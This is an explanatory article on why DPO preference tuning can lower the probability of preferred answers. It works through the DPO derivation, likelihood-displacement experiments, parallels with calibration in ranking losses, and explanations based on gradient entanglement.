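# Why preference tuning can make preferred answers less likely

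## Preference tuning and the falling probability of preferred answers

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training that comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus, and usually after a round of training on example answers. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a person or another model marks the better answer in each pair. Training then adjusts the model to favour answers like the better ones over answers like the worse ones. Lambert (2026) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this stage mainly shapes the style of a chatbot's replies, including their tone, warmth and layout. Developers also use it to make models refuse dangerous requests.

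During training with direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular preference-tuning method, the better answer in a pair often becomes less probable than it was at the start. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, still falls because the worse answer loses probability faster. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about why this happens and whether it does any harm.

### How a language model assigns a probability to an answer

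A language model handles text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, the network computes a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding, that represents the context. Multiplying the embedding by a matrix gives one number for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities that sum to one. To generate an answer, the software draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats.

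The same machinery gives a probability for any answer, including one that the model did not write. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each taken in the context of the tokens before it:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $y_k$ is its $k$-th token and $y_{<k}$ is the response tokens before it. The symbol $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where it denotes a policy, a rule for choosing actions. In this case the policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses, and $\theta$ stands for its parameters.

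Products like this shrink quickly. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, has a probability of about $10^{-105}$. Logarithms turn the product into a sum that is easier to work with, giving this response a log-probability of about −241. On this scale (natural logarithms throughout), a drop of 1 makes the response about 2.7 times less likely, and a drop of 10 makes it about 22,000 times less likely. A long answer has a lower log-probability than a short one simply because it has more tokens, so −241 on its own is not a measure of quality. The useful measure is the change in the log-probability of one fixed answer.

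Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) acts on these sums directly. Developers supply example responses, and training raises the log-probability of each one, token by token.

Each example in preference-tuning data consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a dispreferred response $y^-$. Many papers call the two responses chosen and rejected, or winner and loser. Preference labels are popular because they are easy to collect. As Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, an open-ended question may have many acceptable answers, and a rater can often pick the better of two without being able to write the ideal one. But the label records only which answer is better, so both may be excellent or both may be poor.

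The responses in the preference pairs can be on-policy, sampled from the model about to be trained, or off-policy, taken from elsewhere, such as a public dataset of other models' answers. Developers often run SFT on the preferred responses from the same dataset they will use for preference tuning, so those responses start that stage with an artificially high probability.

### Ranking losses

Learning to rank, the branch of machine learning that orders items such as web search results by relevance, used training on comparisons before chatbots existed. Researchers in the field classify losses by how many items each one scores at a time. A pointwise loss scores one item against a target, a pairwise loss scores two items against each other, and a listwise loss scores a whole list at once. DPO is pairwise. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues,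 2024) introduces a loss that compares any number of responses to a prompt. It becomes exactly the DPO loss when there are two responses and all the weight goes to the better one. The paper also introduces a companion loss that classifies one response at a time, which makes it close to a pointwise loss.

### Where the DPO loss comes from

Before DPO, the standard recipe was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fitted a reward model, a network that gives each response a score $r(x,y)$, and then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. The link between scores and labels was the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952:

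$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their derivation starts from the goal that RLHF already had, for a given prompt $x$:

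$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before preference tuning. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses that the policy itself produces. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The constant $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy could shift toward strange responses that the reward model was never trained to score properly.

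This problem has an exact solution. Write the goal as a single average and define a new distribution, the reference model tilted towards high reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

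Unfortunately nobody can compute it. The normalising term $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities sum to one, is a sum over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^{200}$ responses of 200 tokens alone. The trick in DPO is to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

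The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so the subtraction removes it. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, ask for the parameters that make the observed labels most likely, and the result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

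The discussion below uses three quantities from this formula. The log ratio of a response, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is the change in its log-probability since the start of preference tuning. The implicit reward is $\beta$ times the log ratio, and it takes the place of a reward model's score. The margin is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one. All three are zero at the start, when the policy and the reference model are the same. A response with a negative implicit reward is less probable than it was under the reference model.

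The loss depends on the margin alone, and a margin can grow while both implicit rewards sink. This is easy to miss when reading the gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters. For one pair with margin $m$, each step moves them along

$$\beta\, \sigma(-m)\,(g_+ - g_-)$$

where $g_+$ is the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability and $g_-$ is the same gradient for the dispreferred response.

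The factor in front shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs that the policy already orders correctly have little effect on the update. Rafailov and colleagues labelled the first term in the brackets as increasing the likelihood of the preferred response and the second as decreasing the likelihood of the dispreferred one. Each label is right for its own term, but both terms change the same parameters, so the change in the preferred response's likelihood depends on their sum. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the update more carefully as increasing the *relative* log-probability of preferred to dispreferred responses, and that description has held up.

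DPO spread quickly because it takes little compute and runs much like ordinary supervised training. Lambert lists Zephyr-β, in October 2023, as the model that started the trend, followed by Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3 and Nemotron 4 340B. The original DPO code logs the implicit rewards of preferred and dispreferred responses separately, so anyone who trained a model with it could see the reward for preferred responses fall.

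### The fall in numbers

A small experiment by Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, shows the effect. They trained GPT-2 Medium, an old OpenAI model with 355 million parameters, for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human judgements released by the AI company Anthropic. The table gives the log-probability of whole responses, averaged over the 100 pairs.

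| Responses | After epoch 1 | After epoch 100 | After epoch 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −247.2 | −280.5 | −308.3 |
| Dispreferred | −258.9 | −334.5 | −436.9 |
| Gap between the two | 11.7 | 54.0 | 128.6 |

Judged by the loss, this run went very well. The starting model was also the reference model, so the margin is $\beta$ times the growth in the gap, which grew by 116.9 between the first and last columns. If $\beta$ were 0.1, a common setting, the average margin would have risen by about 11.7, and a pair with a margin that large adds almost nothing to the loss. Meanwhile, the log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 61.1, making a typical one about $10^{26}$ times less likely than after the first epoch. The margin improved only because the log-probability of the dispreferred responses fell further, by 178.0.

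A thousand passes over 100 examples is far more than anyone would use in practice. In the same paper, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were trained for three epochs. But more than half of the fall in the preferred responses' log-probabilities had already happened by epoch 100. The run shows that the loss and these log-probabilities can fall together. Sasaki and Sato recorded them while studying why DPO changes so few of a model's parameters, and did not test whether the model's answers got worse.

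Another reason not to infer harm directly from the table is that these responses were extremely unlikely both before and after training. A log-probability of −247.2 corresponds to a probability of about $10^{-107}$, so the model would practically never produce a typical one word for word, and the probability lost was negligible in absolute terms. The fall matters if it reflects a wider change in the model, because the parameters that made these responses less likely also shape everything else the model writes.

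### Likelihood displacement

The effect got its usual name from Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Take a model before training ($\theta_{\mathrm{init}}$) and after training ($\theta_{\mathrm{fin}}$) on a preference dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and suppose that training did reduce the loss. Likelihood displacement has occurred if

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}} \ln \pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{fin}}}(y^+ \mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}} \ln \pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{init}}}(y^+ \mid x)$$

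In words, the preferred responses are on average less probable than before, although the loss has improved. The same comparison for one pair defines displacement for that pair. The definition covers DPO and any similar loss that uses the difference between two log-probabilities. Any fall counts, however small, and because the definition uses an average, some preferred responses may become more probable even when the dataset counts as displaced. The GPT-2 table starts after the first epoch, so the definition can't strictly be applied to it, but the log-probability of the preferred responses would have had to rise by more than 61 in that epoch to change the result.

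Lambert calls the effect "preference displacement". In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) use "probability displacement" in a slightly more specific sense, for the tendency of the probabilities of both responses in a pair to approach zero.

Probabilities over all possible responses sum to one, so if both responses in a pair lose probability, other responses must gain it, even though the pair contains no judgement about them. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes this point and reports that, in practice, probability shifts towards responses outside the training distribution. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse.

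It is hard to trace how probability shifts in answers of several hundred tokens, so Razin and colleagues studied one-token answers. They used prompts from the Persona dataset, each of which contains a statement and asks the model whether it agrees. They ran one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, then applied DPO to a single prompt with a single pair, such as "Yes" over "No". They repeated each setup ten times with different prompts and averaged the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training. Single-token probabilities are easy to interpret, and these falls were large.

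Training Meta's Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03. The tokens that gained probability were lowercase "yes" and versions of the word with a space in front, so a user would hardly notice the change. This is benign displacement, and it shows that the size of the fall alone is a poor measure of harm.

The small model OLMo-1B did much worse when trained to prefer "No" over "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the tokens that gained probability included several forms of "Yes" as well as "No" with a leading space. Training on two answers that both expressed disagreement had made agreement more likely. Llama-3-8B behaved similarly when trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes". The probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No", "Never" and "Maybe" were among the tokens that rose. These are toy settings with one prompt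 and one-word answers, so they cannot show how often catastrophic displacement happens in ordinary training, but they do show that lost probability can go to answers with the opposite meaning.

### Who reported it, and what they blamed

Several groups noticed the fall in 2024, within about a year of the DPO paper. In April, *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* compared DPO with KTO and NCA on Eurus-7B, a model for reasoning tasks. NCA is the one-response-at-a-time loss from Chen and colleagues, though the paper used its pairwise form. The margin grew under all three methods, but the implicit reward of the preferred responses dropped below zero under DPO, while it stayed positive and kept rising under the other two. The final rewards ranked the methods in the same order as their performance, with KTO first and DPO last, so the paper suggested that raising the preferred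 reward is especially valuable for reasoning. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence is only a correlation across three methods that differ in other ways.

In the same month, *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) linked the decline to the choice of reference model and treated the decline as expected after SFT on the preferred responses. According to Razin and colleagues, Tajwar and colleagues pointed to the model's limited capacity and to interference from training on many examples or tokens at once, and Pal and colleagues also pointed to this interference.

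The one-token experiments were run partly in response to these proposals. They used one prompt and one token per answer, so no other examples or tokens could interfere, but the probability of the preferred answer still fell. It also fell in base models that had not been through SFT. So none of these factors is necessary for the effect, although any of them may still make it worse in a full-sized run.

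Pipano and colleagues cite eleven works that report the falling probability of preferred answers, and describe the theoretical understanding of it as partial. Lambert writes that its exact impact in practice is not well known, and mentions it as one possible reason why methods that train on fresh samples from the model can outperform plain DPO.

Researchers have taken four positions on why preference tuning can make preferred answers less likely. Some attribute the fall to the loss, which constrains the difference between two scores but not how high or low both scores are. Others attribute it to the data, and expect the largest falls when the two answers in a pair are so similar that making one less likely also makes the other less likely. A third group attributes it to the dynamics of training. They argue that pushing down a response that is already unlikely reduces the probability of almost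 everything else and shifts it to the model's single most likely output. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes this under its usual name, the squeezing effect. A fourth group holds that the mathematics of DPO predicts the fall, and that it often does no harm.

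## The first explanation: ranking losses fix differences, not levels

The simplest explanation is that the loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected answers and has no term for keeping the preferred answer likely. A model can therefore do well on its objective while the preferred answer becomes less likely. If this is right, the loss is enough to explain the drop, without interference between training examples or quirks of the network.

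Engineers who build search and advertising systems ran into the same problem before DPO existed. They had a practical reason to measure it, because advertising systems rank ads by the order of their scores and also use the scores' values to set prices.

### Adding a constant to every score

A ranking model takes a query and a document and outputs a score $s$. The search engine then sorts the documents by score. The label $y$ is 1 if the document is relevant (or if a user clicked on it) and 0 if not. RankNet, a classic pairwise loss, has this form when document $i$ should rank above document $j$:

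$$\ell_{\mathrm{pair}} = -\log \sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

The usual pointwise loss compares one document's score with its own label:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{point}} = -y \log \sigma(s) - (1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(s)\big)$$

Replace the scores in RankNet with implicit rewards and the result is the DPO loss.

Suppose a relevant document scores 2 and an irrelevant one scores 0. The pairwise loss is 0.127, and the pointwise loss, summed over both documents, is 0.820. If we subtract 10 from both scores, the difference is still 2, so the pairwise loss is still 0.127. But the pointwise loss rises to 8.0, because a score of −8 means a predicted 0.03% chance that the relevant document is relevant.

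*Scale Calibration of Deep Ranking Models* (Yan, Qin and colleagues, 2022) calls a loss translation-invariant if adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged. RankNet and the popular listwise softmax loss both have this property. The paper calls a model scale calibrated if some fixed increasing function turns each of its scores into the expected label, such as the true chance of a click. The pointwise loss produces calibrated scores because it reaches its minimum when $\sigma(s)$ equals that chance.

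A translation-invariant loss cannot guarantee calibration. If a set of scores minimises the loss, adding the same constant to every score produces another set that minimises it too. No single increasing function can turn both sets into the same click rates.

People mostly accept that ranking losses fix only the differences between scores because comparisons are easier to learn from. Yu, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Explain then Rank*, point out that it is much easier to tell which of two documents is more relevant than whether one document is good enough for a complex query. Preference labels for chatbots are likewise easier to give than absolute ratings, but they don't record how good each answer is on its own.

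### What happened in search ranking

Bai, Jagerman and colleagues (2023), in *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance*, trained the same small neural network with several losses. One of their datasets was Web30K, a public collection of about 31,500 queries with an average of 119 documents each. They measured the order of the results with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights relevant documents more heavily near the top of the first ten. They measured the level of the scores with LogLoss, the pointwise loss averaged over documents. A model that gave every document a 50% chance of relevance would have a LogLoss of 0.693.

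| Training method | NDCG@10 (higher is better) | LogLoss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise sigmoid loss | 0.4626 | 0.5996 |
| Listwise softmax loss | 0.4578 | 23.7719 |
| Softmax loss, then Platt scaling | 0.4578 | 0.6103 |
| Sigmoid loss plus softmax loss | 0.4665 | 0.6239 |
| Regression-compatible loss | 0.4680 | 0.6031 |

The softmax model sorted documents about as well as the pointwise model, but its scores were meaningless as probabilities. Its LogLoss of 23.77 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the actual labels was about one in 20 billion.

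Platt scaling fixed nearly all of this by correcting the level and scale of the scores. It fits a logistic curve, with one slope and one offset, from a finished model's scores to the labels. The curve keeps the documents in the same order, so NDCG@10 did not change, while LogLoss fell to 0.6103.

The pointwise loss ranked better than softmax on Web30K, but softmax ranked better on the paper's other two datasets (0.6993 against 0.6852 on Yahoo, and 0.6839 against 0.6560 on Istella). Yan and colleagues also used Web30K, with a somewhat different set-up, and softmax ranked better there too. Its NDCG@10 was 0.5002, against 0.4566 for the pointwise loss, and its LogLoss was 2.66, against 0.586. The two groups' pointwise LogLoss figures nearly agree, but their softmax figures differ by a factor of nine, as one would expect if the softmax loss does not fix the level of the scores.

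The level also doesn't settle as training goes on. Each small batch of queries moves a neural network's scores by slightly different amounts. Later batches correct movements that spoil the differences between scores, but not movements that all the scores share, so the shared movements can add up. Yan and colleagues argue that in most practical situations the average score will drift towards plus or minus infinity. In their plots for the Istella dataset, the drift over 100,000 training steps was on a scale of tens for RankNet and thousands for softmax.

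They then tested the losses on Google's sponsored search system, training on five months of data. The softmax loss cut the average predicted click rate by 99.6% relative to the pointwise loss already in use. It also made the ranking 1.8% worse on AUC, a measure of how often a clicked ad outranks an unclicked one. In this system, a 0.5% change has a significant business effect. Platt scaling restored the average predicted click rate but couldn't restore the ranking. The drift at first affected only the level of the predictions, but over a long enough run it seems to have damaged their order as well.

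The same loss pushed scores down in one system and up in another, which matters for the comparison with DPO. In the advertising system, the softmax scores fell. On Istella, Bai and colleagues found an average gap of 0.956 between the predicted and actual rates of relevance. Since 96.3% of the documents in that dataset are irrelevant, the gap can only be this large if the model rated nearly everything as relevant, so its scores must have risen.

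### Getting both the order and the level right

The obvious fix is to train on a weighted sum of the pointwise loss and the softmax loss. Adding a constant to every score changes the pointwise loss, and therefore the sum, so training also determines the level of the scores. In the table, the combined model does well on both measures and ranks better than models trained on either loss alone.

The two parts still pull against each other. Write $P_i$ for the true chance that document $i$ is relevant. Leaving out a normalising factor, the softmax loss is

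$$-\sum_i y_i \log \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

and it reaches its minimum when $s_i = \log P_i$ plus any constant. The pointwise loss reaches its minimum when $s_i = \log P_i - \log(1-P_i)$. Take two documents with chances of 0.8 and 0.2. The best gap between their scores is 1.39 under the softmax loss and 2.77 under the pointwise loss, and no choice of constant makes these agree. The conflict is therefore about the gap between the scores. Level causes no conflict, because the softmax loss accepts any level.

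The regression-compatible loss of Bai and colleagues keeps the pointwise part and changes the other, replacing $e^{s}$ with $\sigma(s)$:

$$-\sum_i y_i \log \frac{\sigma(s_i)}{\sum_j \sigma(s_j)}$$

This expression is smallest when the values $\sigma(s_i)$ are proportional to the true chances $P_i$. The pointwise loss is smallest when they equal the true chances, which also makes them proportional, so the same scores now minimise both parts. The new listwise part does not fix the level of these values by itself, because multiplying them all by the same factor leaves it unchanged. This is why a model trained on Web30K with the listwise part alone had a LogLoss of 1.17.

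On YouTube Search, the existing model used the pointwise loss, and its click predictions could not shift noticeably because later stages of the system relied on them. In offline tests, the simple sum of losses improved NDCG@10 by 0.15% but worsened click prediction, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, by 0.37%. The regression-compatible loss improved NDCG@10 by 0.13% and click prediction by 0.22%. In a live test on millions of users, it raised the rate of clicks from search by 0.66%, and YouTube adopted it.

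Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Self-boosted Framework for Calibrated Ranking*, go further and offer a proof that pairwise and pointwise losses always have different optima. But the proof treats a pair with equal labels as evidence against document 1 outranking document 2, while their pairwise loss skips such pairs. Suppose the two documents have chances of 0.8 and 0.2 of a positive label. Without the ties, and with independent labels as the proof assumes, the score gap that minimizes the pairwise loss is $\log(0.64/0.04) = 2.77$, the same as the pointwise gap. So RankNet and the pointwise loss can agree, and the pairwise form does not rule out a sensible level, though something else has to set it.

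### The same freedom in DPO

The derivation of DPO relies on a constant that depends only on the prompt and cancels out of the loss. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that it also cancels out of the listwise generalisation, so neither version of the loss determines that constant.

Suppose that, for some prompt, the reference model gives response A a probability of 0.5, response B 0.3 and all other responses a combined 0.2. The training data contain one pair, with A preferred to B, and $\beta = 1$. Here are two policies that training might produce.

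| | A | B | Everything else | Margin | DPO loss | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.28 | 0.245 | 0.12 |
| Policy 2 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 1.28 | 0.245 | 1.27 |

Under Policy 1, the implicit reward of A is $\log(0.60/0.50) = 0.18$ and that of B is $\log(0.10/0.30) = -1.10$. Under Policy 2, they are −2.12 and −3.40. The difference is 1.28 in both cases, so the losses are identical, even though most people would call the first policy a success and the second almost never gives the preferred answer. Every policy that makes A six times as likely as B has this loss, whether the probability of A is just above zero or as high as 6/7.

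The last column shows that Policy 2 has drifted ten times as far from the reference model as Policy 1, measured by KL divergence. DPO is derived from an objective that penalises this drift, but its loss uses only the probabilities of A and B. Reinforcement learning would penalise the difference, because its penalty is computed on responses sampled from the policy, which include responses other than A and B. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the preference data cover only some of the possible responses, a policy trained with DPO can end up infinitely far from the reference model in KL divergence.

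*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines contextual preference accuracy as the share of comparisons in which training made the preferred response more likely relative to the other one. The paper shows that minimizing the DPO loss also maximizes this accuracy, provided that the model can represent the preferences. Policies 1 and 2 both have an accuracy of 100%. The paper also states that high accuracy alone doesn't establish that a policy's answers are better.

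*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, a 2024 Google paper by Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, makes the case most forcefully. It assumes that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model has a separate adjustable parameter for each response. Under these assumptions, a policy minimises the DPO loss exactly when the dispreferred responses have zero probability (in the limit) and every preferred response has some probability above zero, however small. For example, a policy that gives A a probability of 0.001, B zero and all other responses together 0.999 would minimise the loss. This holds for any value of $\beta$, which, according to Fisch and colleagues, can slow the approach to such a solution but cannot change where training ends up.

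They argue that real training isn't far from this setting, because datasets usually have one label per pair and models have billions of parameters. This is partly convincing, since large models can fit a preference dataset almost perfectly. However, they don't have a separate parameter for each response, and developers stop training long before the loss reaches zero. The result describes all the solutions the loss allows, but in practice training reaches only a small part of that set.

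Measurements on real models are consistent with this explanation. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses while training Pythia-410M, a small open model, on Anthropic's preference data. After the switch from SFT to DPO, both log-probabilities could fall while the gap between them widened.

### Where the comparison with search breaks down

A search engine can add 10 to every document's score, but a language model can't shift all its log-probabilities in the same way. Adding a constant to every response's log-probability multiplies all the probabilities by the same factor, and rescaling them to sum to one gives back the original policy. The labelled responses can only all lose probability if the unlabelled ones gain it, as in Policy 2, where the total probability of the unlabelled responses rose from 0.2 to 0.93.

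Probabilities must sum to one, a constraint that search rankers lacked, but this does almost nothing to fix the probability levels of long answers. The preferred responses in Sasaki and Sato's GPT-2 run were so improbable that the unlabelled ones could absorb all of their probability without any visible change. The constraint matters only when the labelled answers hold a noticeable share of the total, as in the one-word experiments by Razin and colleagues.

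The comparison also fails for Platt scaling, which adjusts scores after training using an offset and a slope. A search engine can do this because its scores are only inputs to later steps, such as an auction. But a language model's probabilities determine what it writes, so if their levels are wrong, its behaviour is wrong too. If Platt scaling were applied to the log-probabilities of whole responses, the offset would cancel when the probabilities were rescaled to sum to one. The slope would make the distribution sharper or flatter, like a chatbot's temperature setting, without changing how the responses rank. Raising the probabilities of only the preferred responses would require a list of them, which doesn't exist for new prompts.

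DPO leaves less freedom than search ranking does, but the consequences are worse. It is also clearer what data is missing, namely comparisons between A and everything else. Suppose that raters pick A over B 78% of the time, which makes 1.28 the correct margin under the Bradley–Terry model, and that their comparisons of A with samples of everything else split evenly. Then A and everything else must have equal implicit rewards, and only one policy fits, with probabilities of about 0.638 for A, 0.106 for B and 0.255 for everything else. This makes A, the preferred answer, more likely than before. If raters had instead picked the other responses over A 97% of the time, Policy 2 would be the right policy, and A's lower probability would reflect their preferences. Data on A and B alone can't distinguish these two cases.

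### When DPO does fix the level

Guo, Li and Chen (2025) made this idea precise in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. They call the problem likelihood underdetermination and trace it to the step from an ideal version of DPO to the one developers run.

The ideal version compares every response with every other. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that supplies the responses for comparison, and let $r_\theta$ be the implicit reward. For one prompt, Guo and colleagues show that this full-population loss has the same gradient as

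$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[s(y)\log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\mu}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{B}(\tfrac12)\,\big\|\,\mathcal{B}(\sigma(r_\theta(y_1)-r_\theta(y_2)))\big)\Big]$$

Here $s(y)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a response drawn at random from $\mu$, minus one half, and $\mathcal{B}(p)$ is the Bernoulli distribution with success probability $p$. The first term raises the log-probability of responses that win more than half of their comparisons and lowers it for those that lose more than half. It acts on the absolute log-probability of each response separately. The second term penalizes unequal implicit rewards and can be computed without preference labels.

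If $\mu$ gives every response some chance of selection, the penalty is zero only when all implicit rewards are equal, so that $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same number for every response. Both distributions sum to one, so that number must be 1, and the policy equals the reference model. The loss contains only differences, but it still fixes the level because those differences now connect every response to every other.

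In practice, training estimates both terms from the labelled pairs, which undoes the effect of the penalty. In the three-outcome example, the penalty would cover only A and B. It would be zero both for the reference model and for a policy with probabilities of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.92, because A and B are each a tenth as likely under that policy as under the reference model.

Guo and colleagues then asked what would happen with a limited set of labels but the complete penalty. If an optimum exists and $\mu$ covers every response, there is a constant $C$ such that

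- every unlabelled or tied response has $\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} = C$
- every labelled response that wins more than it loses has a ratio above $C$
- every labelled response that loses more than it wins has a ratio below $C$.

With only one pair, the preferred response must become more likely. The average of the ratios, weighted by the reference probabilities, has to be 1, and the preferred response has the highest ratio, so its ratio must be above 1. With many pairs the guarantee is weaker. The theorem gives preferred responses higher ratios than unlabelled ones, but if $C$ is less than 1, some preferred responses could still end up below their starting probability. A language model also has too many possible responses for anyone to compute the complete penalty, so the method that Guo and colleagues propose as a remedy uses an approximation.

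This result means that the DPO loss is sound when the comparisons cover every response, and that the problem comes from applying it to comparisons of only a few. Collecting more labels on the same responses wouldn't help, because even a million raters comparing A with B would fix only the ratio of their probabilities and leave their level undetermined. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise points out that even with unlimited data, DPO's solution remains arbitrary on outputs that the data do not cover. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs coverage of the whole response space to guarantee convergence to the best policy, whereas coverage of the region near the reference model can be enough for reinforcement learning. Theorists often avoid the issue by assuming full coverage. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) do so in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, which studies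 a close relative of DPO that has a single optimal policy under this assumption.

No real dataset comes close to this. Most prompts in a preference dataset have only two labelled responses, so in practice the loss never fixes the level.

### The loss allows a fall but does not cause one

A ranking loss doesn't fix the level of the scores, so the level can rise as well as fall. The softmax loss pushed scores down in Google's advertising system and up on the Istella dataset, and translation invariance is consistent with both. But reports about DPO mostly describe falls, so something else must determine the direction.

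Guo and colleagues suggest catastrophic forgetting as a possible cause: further training tends to erode what a model learned earlier. After pretraining and SFT, the labelled responses are far more probable than meaningless text, and forgetting would lower their probabilities. Once the margin is large, the DPO gradient is close to zero, so nothing raises them again. This is plausible, but it is an extra assumption about training that the form of the loss does not imply.

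The three-outcome example shows how much depends on such assumptions. Suppose the model stores one adjustable number for each outcome and uses a softmax to turn the three numbers into probabilities. Starting from the reference model, each DPO step raises A's number, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves the third unchanged. When the margin reaches 1.28, the probabilities of A, B and the third outcome are 0.726, 0.121 and 0.153. The loss is 0.245, the same as for Policies 1 and 2, but A is more likely than under either.

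This holds from any starting point. If the number for A rises at a rate of 1, the logarithm of the normalising sum rises at a rate of $\pi(A) - \pi(B)$, which is always less than 1. So with a single pair, the probability of A rises at every step. Policy 2 has the same loss, but this model would never reach it.

A neural network uses the same weights to compute the probability of every response, so a training step that makes B less likely can also make A less likely. This effect should be stronger the more similar the network's internal representations of A and B are.

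## The second explanation: the two answers in a pair are too alike

When the two answers in a pair are alike, training the model to make the dispreferred one less likely can also lower the probability of the preferred one, by more than training on the preferred one raises it. Researchers have measured similarity by shared words, the model's internal representations, and how close the two answers' ratings are. These measures often identify different pairs as problematic.

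### What one training step does to each answer

As before, $g_+$ and $g_-$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses. With learning rate $\eta$, the DPO update given earlier becomes

$$\Delta\theta = C\,(g_+ - g_-), \qquad C = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)$$

For a small step, the change in any log-probability is roughly the inner product of its gradient with $\Delta\theta$. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, use this to obtain

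$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\|g_+\|^2 - g_+ \cdot g_-\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) \approx C\,\big(g_+ \cdot g_- - \|g_-\|^2\big)$$

The inner product $g_+ \cdot g_-$ appears in both lines. It is large when changes that make one response more likely also make the other more likely. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling "gradient entanglement".

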